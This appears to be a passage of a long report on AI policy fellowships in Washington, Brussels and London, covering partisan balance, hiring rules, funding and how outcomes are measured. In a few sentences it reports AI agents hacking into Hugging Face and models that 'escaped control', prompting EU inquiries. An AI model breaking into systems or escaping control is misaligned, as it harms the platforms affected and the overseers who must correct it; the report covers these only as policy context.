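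No public survey appears to cover the political views of AI policy fellows. The closest evidence comes from two groups that overlap with them, effective altruists and technical AI safety researchers.

| Group surveyed | Respondents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, 2022 | 3,567 | 76.6% | 2.9% |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 2,078 | 70% | 4.5% |
| Technical alignment researchers, 2024 | About 125 | About 55% | 4 people |

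The right-leaning share of surveyed effective altruists rose between 2022 and 2024, but 42% fewer people took the second survey, so the number of right-leaning respondents probably fell slightly. People chose whether to take part, and nobody knows the movement's true make-up. *EA Survey 2022* reports that fewer than 10% of respondents saw government and policy as their main route to having an impact. Those respondents may have different politics from the rest.

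The figures for researchers come from *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). Berg and colleagues recruited almost all their respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. They warned that the lack of conservatives could cause problems as policy advocacy becomes a larger part of AI safety work. But their respondents were technical researchers, and Washington programmes recruit from a wider range of people.

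Donation records reveal more about the funders' politics than the fellows'. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given overwhelmingly to Democratic candidates and committees, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet that used data from the campaign-finance tracker OpenSecrets. Horizon publishes its fellows' names, so a researcher could look them up in the same federal records. But many people in their twenties have never made a political donation, so the search would miss most of those with firm party loyalties and little money.

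Earlier jobs can also be a clue to someone's politics. Someone who has worked for a Republican senator is very probably acceptable to other Republicans, because congressional offices usually hire within their party. A job at a nonpartisan research centre is much less informative. The Washington Examiner reported that two of Horizon's leaders came from CSET, whose founder, Jason Matheny, went on to run RAND and sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board. In October 2023 Matheny told colleagues that RAND's work had informed export controls and a forthcoming executive action by the Biden administration. RAND does much of its work for whichever government is in office, so this is weak evidence of anyone's party loyalty, and even weaker evidence about Horizon's fellows. A Republican might still take it as a sign of sympathy with Democrats.

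The most useful missing data are the party loyalties of applicants, fellows and alumni. If few Republicans apply, a programme should advertise in different places. If many apply but few get in, it should examine its selection process. If Republicans join but then leave the field, the programme should find out whether they can get jobs. A survey at a single stage could not distinguish these problems.

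### The attack from the right

In September 2026, several AI leaders called for slower development because of the risk of catastrophe. The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism, which it blamed for the alarm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (Forlini). David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for rules that could handicap the United States (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

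*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies were also targeting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to effective altruism, but Scribner notes that Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist. An office may likewise associate a fellow with the movement because of who paid for her training, even if she has nothing to do with it.

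The critics' best evidence is about money. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner, about four times the seed funding that Open Philanthropy had provided. Wang (2026) went further in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article for The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang alleged a premeditated campaign to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, run through political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups.

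Grants to many organisations show that a few donors have wide influence, but not that the organisations take orders or agree on a slowdown. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and some of its fellows have argued publicly against heavy regulation. To show coordination, a critic would need evidence such as shared instructions to fellows, or grants that depended on supporting a particular bill.

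The movement also seems unlikely to have created public concern about AI. Forlini notes that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the administration's campaign began, and that most Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll doesn't show where that concern came from, because a successful campaign by effective altruists would also have raised it. The range of worried public figures is better evidence, because it includes conservatives who seem unlikely to join a movement whose members mostly lean left. Townhall's *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI* (2025) lists Senator Josh Hawley, Florida governor Ron DeSantis and the broadcaster Steve Bannon among those on the right who have called for AI safety and security.

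Forlini suggests that officials are using culture-war rhetoric to discredit a broader anxiety before it leads to legislation. The officials also have their own reasons to oppose regulation, including competition with China and fear of a fall in AI shares. Whatever their motives, the attack makes it harder for the programmes to recruit conservatives.

### Criticism from the left

Critics on the left also object to the influence of effective altruist donors. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. On this view, effective altruism helps powerful technology companies, whereas Sacks thinks groups linked to it will hold American companies back.

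In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) argues that the field's spending on speculation about superintelligence takes money from realistic dangers and the experienced people who understand them. As an analogy, Greenwood imagines the United States spending almost everything on new science graduates and bloggers worried about superintelligent dogs flying drones, instead of paying aviation experts to study drones hitting passenger jets. Deborah Raji and others made a similar complaint about Horizon's fellows in 2023.

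The analogy is unfair to some of the work. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A fellow working on reporting rules for such incidents is responding to something that has already happened, and the same rules could give early warning of worse incidents. But Greenwood is right that a field can spend too much on clever beginners, and the programmes that recruit experienced regulators and security officials partly answer that objection.

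The complaint about priorities is harder to answer. Donors could reply that they fund work on catastrophic risk because other funders neglect it. This reply would be more convincing if they published how much money each subject receives and how many congressional staff work on it.

The disagreement will have practical consequences in January. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, hopes the new Democratic majority will pay more attention to consumer protection. A Democratic chair who wants a bill on AI scams or unfair pricing may have little use for a fellow who has studied only loss of control. Programmes that recruit more Republicans in response to the White House could still have trouble placing people with Democrats if they neglect consumer protection.

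### Recruiting and placing conservatives

One remedy is to train people whom Republican offices already trust. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* describes an eight-week, part-time course in Washington for conservative policy professionals. The summer 2026 round had 20 places and ran from 29 May to 24 July. Fellows met for Friday lunches and Tuesday dinners, went on a weekend retreat, and wrote a two-page memo or an equivalent project with help from a mentor. They could receive $1,500 if their employer's ethics office allowed it.

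The course requires no technical background and takes two to four hours a week, or 16 to 32 hours in all. It covers how AI works, along with chips, energy, defence, jobs and AI's effects on children and families. Someone in a Republican office could use much of this without accepting any particular view of catastrophic risk.

The foundation lists 38 fellows and alumni from its summer 2025 and winter 2026 rounds. Nine work for individual Republican members of Congress, including Senators Josh Hawley and Todd Young, and six work for congressional committees or subcommittees. Three are at the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank. Because most fellows already have jobs, the course can teach people in Republican offices without finding them a host. For the same reason, the list isn't evidence that the fellowship helped them get those jobs. If the six committee staff work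 for the Republican majority, they may also be among those at risk in January.

Horizon instead places its own recruits with conservative employers, including the Heritage Foundation. A year there gives a technologist a conservative supervisor, colleagues who can recommend her to Republican offices, and an employer on her CV that those offices recognise. Heritage gets an adviser at little or no cost. The Washington Examiner doesn't report how many Horizon fellows have gone to Heritage, so these placements could be common or rare.

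GovAI tries to mix people with different views in the same cohort. It promises "intellectual diversity and bipartisanship" in its Washington fellowship, and its alumni, affiliates and staff include people who have worked at Heritage and the Foundation for American Innovation. A mixed group can improve research. For example, a conservative fellow might point out that a proposed licence would give a federal agency too much power. But GovAI doesn't publish its fellows' political views, and it could meet its promise with one conservative in a cohort or with ten.

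### What nine Republican and six Democratic placements show

By late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in congressional offices held by Republicans and six in offices held by Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner. This is good evidence against the simplest charge, that Horizon serves only Democrats. It isn't evidence of a preference for Republicans, because a split at least this uneven would happen about 61% of the time if each of the 15 fellows were equally likely to go to either party.

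The count also leaves out most of Horizon's work. Founders Pledge counted more than 50 Horizon fellows, many of whom went to agencies and think tanks. A programme could divide its congressional placements evenly between the parties and still send nearly everyone else to institutions that favour one party.

Even a complete count of fellows by host would not reveal their own politics. Nine Republicans could have gone to the Republican offices and six Democrats to the Democratic ones, or all 15 could have been Democrats willing to work for anyone. The second possibility is unlikely because Republican offices care about loyalty, though they may care less when a technical adviser is free for a year. An office has more reason to consider a fellow's loyalty if it later hires her and pays her itself, so Horizon could learn more by reporting how many of the nine stayed in Republican jobs.

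Party balance can also hide agreement about AI. Nine Republicans and six Democrats who all favoured strict licensing would look balanced to a party leader but not to a critic of licensing. Any anonymous survey of applicants should therefore ask about both party loyalty and views on AI risk.

Horizon will also have to decide what balance means in the new Congress. Its 2027 fellows will approach hosts in April and May, when Democrats run every committee. If fellows choose the most influential offices, most may go to Democrats. A fixed quota would prevent this but could push some fellows into offices where they don't want to work. Recruiting more Republicans before the host search would be better, since they would have their own reasons to join Republican offices.

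### Shared programmes or separate ones

Separate programmes have an advantage in trust. *Making a conservative case for alignment* draws on briefings with Republican lawmakers and argues that the field needs "genuine conservatives", not people pretending to be. This is sensible because a lawmaker who catches a briefer faking conservative views will probably distrust the technical advice too. The lawmakers understood complex technical ideas well, and the briefers made the most progress by stressing competition with other countries and how fast AI was improving.

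Conservatives also disagree with one another about AI. Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* describes a new field in which support for small government can clash with distrust of technology companies, and the wish to protect American jobs with the wish to lead the world in AI. A former aide to Senator Hawley and a former aide to David Sacks might give opposite advice on the same bill. A conservative programme can include both views, but a mixed cohort with one Republican may treat her opinion as the party's.

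That is one form of tokenism. Another is to recruit a few conservatives to appear on the programme's website but give them no say in how the programme is run. A programme can reduce both risks by recruiting several conservatives at a time and having others help choose fellows, plan the teaching and supervise research.

Separate programmes could also make AI safety more partisan. If Republicans learn mainly about competition with China and Democrats mainly about consumer protection, they may disagree even about what a safety test measures. Each group would also meet fewer people from the other party, whose help they would need to pass a bill that was nine votes short in the Senate.

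AI safety doesn't yet divide clearly along party lines. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* argued that Republicans were far better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. The administration's attacks in September 2026 count against that prediction, but Moran's bills give it some support. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* described growing unease on the right when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on AI regulation. If safety becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans who share the concern will find it harder to say so. Policies that only one party supports are also easy to reverse, as President Trump showed when he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

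It is probably best to teach the technology to both parties together and keep some separate sessions for politics and careers. Republican and Democratic aides could spend a morning examining a company's safety tests together, then meet in party groups to decide what their own members should do about them. The conservative fellowship could provide the Republican group, and GovAI or Stanford could host the shared session. Organisers could ask each aide to explain the other party's main objection, and have someone from that party judge whether the explanation was fair.

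## Pipelines in London, Brussels and other policy centres

Most officials who work on AI in London and Brussels keep their jobs after an election, so party balance matters less for programmes there than for those in Washington. Rules on whom a government may hire are a bigger obstacle. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, normally hires only EU citizens. Britain's AI Security Institute can hire engineers of almost any nationality but has stricter rules for policy staff. A fellowship in Washington can pay someone to work in a government office, while one in Brussels may have to place them in a think tank and help them apply for an official job later.

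### Getting hired by the Commission and Parliament

Permanent Commission officials usually enter through a competitive exam. In 2026 the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) reopened the main graduate exam for the first time since 2019. Euronews (2026) reported that 50,000 to 60,000 people were likely to apply for 1,490 places on a reserve list from which EU institutions recruit, but 174,727 applied, 45% of them from Italy (EPSO, *AD5 Graduates*, 2026). About 750 were expected to get permanent jobs, with starting pay of up to €6,758 a month (Kiorri and Yilmaz, *The EU offers about €6,000 a month and a lifelong job*, 2026). That would be one in 233 applicants, slightly worse odds than at GovAI in 2025. Applications closed in March and testing was due to start only in the autumn. A training programme can't sensibly plan around an exam this infrequent, slow and competitive.

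Fixed-term contracts are a more realistic route. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the EU's AI Act, expects about 40 openings for contract agents in 2027 if the budget allows. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) asks for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. Lawyers with a master's degree need at least two years' experience in a field such as EU digital law, competition law or product safety. The call sets no minimum experience for technologists, who can specialise in anything from model testing to chip supply chains. Operations staff would track dealings with AI companies and notice missed deadlines, so the office needs capable organisers, whom research fellowships tend to overlook.

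Applicants had to register in EPSO's database and fill in a separate form by 8 September 2026. When a job opens, recruiters search the forms for the best matches, who may then take a multiple-choice test and have an interview. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years, after which the person must find another kind of post or leave. The Commission also employs temporary agents, who fill a vacant post for a set period or do highly specialised work.

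Contract agents must be EU citizens and speak two official EU languages, one of them thoroughly. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), an advertisement for an assistant at the AI Office, requires level B2 in the second language, roughly enough to take part in a meeting. It encourages applications from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden, but reserves no posts for them.

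The Commission also borrows staff from other public bodies, as seconded national experts. Under Commission rules, they must be employees of a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation and have worked there for at least 12 months. They also need three years of relevant experience, according to the University of Zagreb Faculty of Law's *SNE recruitment* (2026). A German ministry could lend an official who works on AI, but a fellow on Talos's payroll would not normally qualify. In the United States, by contrast, a qualifying nonprofit can lend its employee to an agency. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted looser rules that let its secretariat accept experts from other employers case by case.

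Paid traineeships are the easiest way in for a recent graduate. The European Commission takes around 1,000 trainees twice a year for five months and pays them about €1,538 a month (European Commission, 2026). EU4Georgia reports 36,000 applications a year for nearly 2,000 places, about 18 per place, with a few places going to people from outside the EU. A traineeship can give an engineer the experience of government that technical candidates often lack, though it won't make anyone an AI specialist.

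The European Parliament works more like Congress in that its members choose their own assistants. Members can accept outside help but may have to disclose it. Parliament's rules require members' informal cross-party groups to declare support in cash or in kind, including secretarial assistance, and a fellow on an outside salary would probably count as support in kind.

### Staffing the AI Office

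Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand documents from the developers of the most advanced models, test those models and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, contrasted these powers with the 36 people in the unit that would use them. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had given a slightly higher figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, she counted more than 140 staff in the whole office and over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds.

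The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people between them that summer, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Filling all 40 new posts would increase that by 56% if nobody left. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already argued that the two units needed at least 200. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks want the 36-person team to grow to 160 by 2030.

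Even funded posts can be hard to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, found that recent advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, but technical workers at top AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the office still hadn't filled the post at least nine months later. By the time enforcement began, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

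The citizenship rule also shrinks the pool. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that few AI specialists have European nationality, and that many of those in demand move to the United States or choose cities such as London and Paris over Brussels. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, suspected there was also an unwritten political preference for a mix of nationalities. Still, the office has attracted some strong recruits, including Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute.

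A training programme could help with the delays by having every eligible fellow register with EPSO and practise the multiple-choice test during the course, so that they are ready when a suitable job opens. The AI Office seems to know that recruitment needs staff, since the assistant it advertised for in summer 2026 might help organise interviews and screen applications.

### The Talos Fellowship

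Talos runs the main specialist fellowship for Brussels, which trains about 50 people a year and was previously called the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* says that Cillian Crosson founded Talos's predecessor, Training for Good, in 2021, and that it later split into Talos and a journalism programme.

Fellows first spend eight weeks on an online course, with weekly readings and guest speakers. According to a Talos Network advertisement for the spring 2026 round, the syllabus starts with the risks of advanced AI and ways of regulating them, then covers the EU's other digital laws, its industrial strategy, national security and the economy. Each fellow also writes a policy brief for publication. The course covers the institutions of one place in more detail than BlueDot's does, which is useful to someone who wants to work there.

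The fellows then spend a week in Brussels. Israel Mason-Williams, a doctoral student in the spring 2025 cohort, heard from people at the AI Office and its parent department, and took part in workshops on the EU policy cycle and on pitching a new policy. The week ended at Place du Luxembourg, a square beside the Parliament where EU policy workers go to drink. Mason-Williams (2025) writes in *Israel Mason-Williams* that Talos chose 20 fellows from "thousands of applicants", which would mean at least 100 for each place. He stayed in his doctoral programme and wrote a paper on why AI research needs stronger standards before governments base rules on it.

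Many fellows go on to a paid placement of four to six months, with hosts including the OECD's AI policy team, the Centre for European Policy Studies and The Future Society. In *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, introduces three fellows. Thomas van Damme joined its foresight team to work on AI scenarios. Jonathan Jacqueminet and Zoe Kratira, who have backgrounds in economics and machine learning, joined its advanced AI team. Talos funded all three placements.

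Applicants to Talos fill in a form that takes less than an hour. Shortlisted applicants do a 90-minute test task and a 30-minute automated interview, and the best then have a live interview with Talos staff. A host may also interview them, but fellows can still do the training if no host accepts them. For the spring 2026 round, applications closed on 25 October 2025 and placements began in April, less than six months later. Horizon's 2027 fellows will wait about ten months after their application deadline.

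Talos strongly prefers EU citizens because many influential jobs in the EU institutions are closed to everyone else. In its 2024 call, in Opportunities for Youth's *Apply Now* (2024), Talos said it could not sponsor visas for placements but might consider exceptional non-EU candidates with at least three years' experience.

The projected 2026 budget was €2.5 million, or about €50,000 per fellow, although some of this was for the separate programme for senior people. Even if all 50 fellows took a €20,000 junior placement and a €1,000 place at the Brussels week, the total would be €1.05 million. The rest presumably pays for staff, teaching and the senior programme.

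Fellows face a gap between the placement and any Commission job. A spring 2026 fellow could have answered the AI Office's call for contract agents before her placement ended in October, but the jobs are for 2027. She might need other work for several months, and a think tank or company could easily hire her before the Commission does. A small grant for eligible fellows waiting for a Commission decision would probably keep some of them available.

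### Relying on one American donor

Most of Talos Network's money has come from Coefficient Giving, through Good Ventures. In its appeal for 2026, Talos reported that this limits where its fellows can work. Government institutions and some think tanks can be sensitive about who pays for outside fellows. Some also face regulations or internal obstacles that prevent them from taking staff funded entirely by a single US donor.

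Talos responded by seeking €200,000 from other donors solely for placements in European government institutions, enough to fund ten junior placements. It wanted to raise €500,000 in total from new sources, a fifth of its budget, and hoped this would help it approach large European foundations.

The claim is plausible, but Talos made it while asking for money and did not name an institution that had refused a fellow. It also listed "Does funding source actually matter to European institutions?" among its uncertainties. Even if all the money came from Europe, a fellow employed by Talos would still fall outside the Commission's definition of a seconded expert. Different funding may do more to help fellows enter national ministries and agencies, depending on each country's rules.

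One new grant to Talos became public in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a recommended $129,000 (roughly €110,000), more than half of what Talos sought but under 5% of its budget. The institute is also based in the United States, campaigns for AI regulation, including in Brussels, and has hosted Talos fellows. A ministry worried about outside influence might be no happier with this donor than with Coefficient Giving. Conrad's earlier crowdfunding appeal to individual donors raised nothing. Money from European foundations or a national government would be better.

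### London

In London, the government employs many specialists directly. The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had around 250 staff in August 2025. About 90 were technical, and the other 160 or so worked in policy, operations and other roles. Its initial funding was £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Centre for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, attributed its quick growth to freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy.

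The AI Security Institute pays engineers more than the civil service normally could by adding a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary. Most offers in one of its advertisements fell between £65,000 and £145,000. Tech Nation's *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* lists a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230 at the top level. The employer's pension contribution, 28.97% of the base salary only, adds about £19,900 a year. At the exchange rate Transformer used, £145,000 is about $195,000 before tax. That is well above the top AI Office salary, although British income tax narrows the gap. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

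Hiring is also less rigid than in Brussels. According to AISI's *Careers*, technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, then complete one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. Non-technical applicants have a similar number of interviews and sometimes a presentation or take-home task. The interviews follow civil service requirements, but applicants don't have to structure their answers by situation, task, action and result, as is common elsewhere in government.

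The institute can hire engineers from almost any country and sponsor their visas, but policy and operations staff must meet the civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. An American engineer could therefore move to London for a job there, but an American policy analyst with no other connection to Britain could not. A Canadian analyst would meet the nationality rules but would still need the right to work.

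Some jobs also require security vetting, which depends more on residence than American vetting does. The two lower levels, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Check, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, the highest level, usually requires at least ten. A foreign graduate could meet the two-year requirement while working in a London fellowship or research job, so people who may want a vetted job have a reason to move early.

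GovAI moved its UK office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London in April 2025, which put its fellows closer to officials. That November it held an event there with Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, and Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. It also began lending desks to visitors. GovAI spent roughly $2.4 million on facilities and equipment in 2025 (about 20% of its spending), including the one-off cost of fitting out the office.

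GovAI's secondments to the institute's parent department and the OECD are simpler than anything Talos can arrange with the Commission.

### Canada, East Africa, Asia and the OECD

Until 2026, Canada had a specialist AI policy fellowship at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications* profiles 13 fellows who spent six months working with its researchers. Helen Hayes studied how policy could protect young people who use chatbots, and Moritz von Knebel worked on institutions for governing AI. Noah Favel, an AI adviser to the National Chief who represents First Nations, looked at using AI to reduce Indigenous people's legal costs. Mila paired each fellow with at least one technical adviser, so a lawyer or political scientist could check their understanding before publishing. The fellowship gave experienced professionals a way to test a move into AI policy, but they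 did research and were not placed in ministries.

Nancy Kimaiyo, one of Mila's fellows, works for the World Food Programme at the Dadaab refugee camp in Kenya and studied how AI could support humanitarian decisions in Eastern Africa. Kenya also has ILINA's seminar and the CIPIT fellowship for serving officials. Both teach the subject, but neither gives a newcomer a paid year in a ministry. A funded placement with a Kenyan regulator would fill that gap, and officials CIPIT has already taught could supervise it.

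Foreign-funded placements would be harder to copy in India and China than in Kenya. Indian law bars legislators and government employees from accepting foreign contributions, so an American foundation could not simply pay for an adviser in a legislator's office. China requires foreign nonprofits to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, and forbids them to fund political activities. In both countries, domestic foundations, universities and governments have more freedom to pay for training. Singapore based its AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University, which lets researchers do work for the government without joining the civil service.

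International bodies can be an option for people whom nationality rules exclude elsewhere. The OECD employs citizens of its member countries, including Britain, Canada and the United States, and has taken fellows from Talos and staff from GovAI. A job there can also lead to a secondment to the Commission in Brussels, because the Commission's secondment rules cover employees of intergovernmental organisations. An EU citizen with enough experience could become eligible after working at the OECD for a year. A Talos fellow placed at the OECD would not become eligible this way if Talos remained her employer.

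### Whether European posts matter more

Talos argues that Europe deserves more attention because the EU is the first and largest jurisdiction to implement comprehensive, binding rules for the most advanced models. Companies may then apply the same standards elsewhere to avoid different procedures for each market. Talos also sees the EU's influence in some American state laws. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

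The AI Office has started to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models escaped control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. An adviser to one member of Congress can't demand such answers, and can at best help write a bill that would let an agency demand them.

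The opposing view is that the most important decisions are made in Washington, Beijing and the companies. Developers choose what to train and when to release it, and the American government can restrict the chips they need. The AI Act also has gaps. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into the Act. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the investigation reported, it was unclear how far the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. The investigation also found that worries about competitiveness had slowed the Act down. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for those built into regulated products, to August 2028. Voss, who belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

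Even Europe's hopes for global rules depend partly on Washington. The European Commission renewed its push for an international agreement in November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Its president said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss one.

Whether weak enforcement makes a European job more or less valuable depends on the cause. If the AI Office lacks people who can check a company's safety tests, one more good tester could matter in a unit of about 40. Many of the strictest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and The Future Society and other groups have urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify those claims. But if commissioners are reluctant to act, or the law doesn't cover an incident, another tester will change little. The case for Europe is strongest for technical and legal jobs in enforcement, and much weaker for a general policy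 job in Brussels. The case for Europe would be stronger if a company changed its tests or delayed a release because the AI Office had found a problem.

Few people can choose between working in Washington and Brussels. An American can't join the AI Office without EU citizenship, and a French engineer can't take most US federal jobs. The engineer's realistic alternatives are the UK institute, a think tank or an AI company that pays far more. Donors can fund placements in either capital. The most Horizon spends on a one-year placement would fund about six of Talos's six-month placements, but Horizon can put its fellow in a government office and Talos mostly can't. A donor who wants more expertise inside the AI Office might achieve more by supporting engineers with EU citizenship during the months they wait for a contract.

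## Measuring what the programmes have produced

Most of the published figures measure only whether earlier fellows got jobs in the field. A donor choosing between a placement in Washington and one in Brussels would also want to know what work the fellows did in those jobs, whether it changed a policy, and whether that policy reduced a risk.

### How many alumni stay in the field

Horizon says over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles, but its 2027 call, reproduced by Binghamton University, doesn't give the number of alumni or the date Horizon checked.

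The rate was 100% when Founders Pledge assessed Horizon, which had then placed just over 50 fellows, some of them still in their placements. A perfect rate rarely lasts as a group grows, so the drop isn't alarming. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows and other people in American policy. Every fellow it interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. That caution was sensible, because people tend to speak well of a programme that found them a job and can't know what they would have done without it.

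Horizon also counts over 150 people who had moved into emerging technology policy by the end of 2025. They can't all have been fellows. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from January, reports more than 80 fellows placed since 2022, more than 60 people in the Career Accelerator, and over 1,000 helped through events, advice and headhunting. The 150 may therefore include some people who had a few conversations with Horizon and others whom it paid for a year.

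About 60% of GovAI's alumni are in longer-term AI governance jobs after a year, and most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work. Talos Network gives the clearest count: 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 have jobs that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety. The table also includes TechCongress's count of fellows who became congressional staff.

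| Programme | People counted | What counts as success | When checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Not given | Full-time role in policy or government | After the fellowship, no date given | Over 90% |
| GovAI | Not given | Longer-term role in AI governance | One year after the fellowship | About 60% |
| Talos | 83 alumni | Role contributing directly to advanced AI policy and safety | No date given | 58 people (70%) |
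| TechCongress | 130 fellows | Full-time job on congressional staff | December 2025 | 35 people (27%) |

The programmes define success differently, so nobody can rank them from these figures. Suppose one person leaves a fellowship for a biotechnology job at the State Department, another for technical AI safety research at a company, and a third for a doctorate. Horizon would count only the first as a success, Talos only the second, and GovAI none of them. A single programme can also report very different rates. For example, TechCongress has also said that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, which includes agencies as well as Congress.

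Horizon also asks its standard fellows for more experience than GovAI does, and gives them a year with a possible employer instead of three months of research. A lower rate for GovAI could simply mean that its fellows began further from a permanent job.

Because the group is small, another 83 Talos fellows with the same underlying chance of success could easily produce a rate between about 60% and 80%. Talos also describes an alumni network of over 100 people, so its 83 may leave out recent graduates or people it couldn't trace. If 17 alumni were missing and none had a relevant job, the rate would be 58%.

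AAAS runs the largest programme but publishes the least about its alumni's jobs. Its *Program History* counts 4,645 alumni, but its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) gives no figure for the "many" who remain in policy. On its alumni site, AAAS reports that 76% continued to advocate for specific policies and 88% gained lasting professional connections. A chemistry professor who occasionally writes to her senator about research funding could be in both groups without ever holding another policy job.

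GovAI has just built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers. It could use the database to publish results for each cohort after one, three and five years, along with the number of people it couldn't trace. If other programmes used the same intervals and job categories, donors could at least compare their raw rates.

### From a job to a lower risk

TechCongress credits its fellows with helping to organise the May 2023 Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified. TechCongress publishes where its fellows work, so their placements are easy to confirm. But it describes their work on the hearing in one line, so an outsider can't tell whether a fellow suggested the witnesses, drafted the questions or booked the room.

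The effect on policy is even less certain. Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, proposed licences for developers of advanced AI later that year, but Congress did not pass the proposal. If it had, evaluators would still have had to establish whether the hearing made the difference, and whether it would have gone much the same way without the fellow. They would also have struggled to measure the law's effect on risk, because it might have prevented an accident or only added paperwork, and they could not count accidents that did not happen.

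*TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018), an evaluation based on interviews with ten TechCongress fellows and seven of their supervisors, provides more detailed evidence on fellows' work. Seven fellows had worked on letters from members to agencies or companies, six had helped with hearings, and only two had worked on bills. Fellows were especially useful in meetings with companies and lobbyists, where they could tell when a technical claim was wrong. One noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required.

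Shorr's evaluation is better at showing how fellows help than how much. Shorr did not aim to judge performance or look for weaknesses, and put some suggested changes in a separate confidential report. The supervisors had also received free help, which gave them little reason to complain. One fellow doubted that technical knowledge was the main benefit, and attributed their own success to being "an activist more than a technologist". If that is common, a programme might do as well by teaching advocates some computer science.

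Counting jobs can also miss good work. Allison Jia, the Stanford fellow who improved a definition in a Senate AI bill, did not plan to go straight into policy. A retention rate might count her as a loss, even though her contribution is easier to trace than most.

Programmes could collect more evidence like Jia's. At the end of each placement, the host could name one document that the fellow changed and explain what would probably have happened otherwise. An outside researcher could then check a sample of these claims against earlier drafts and compare the accounts of people on both sides, much as Soskis did for the Nunn-Lugar Act.

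### Whether staff change what members do

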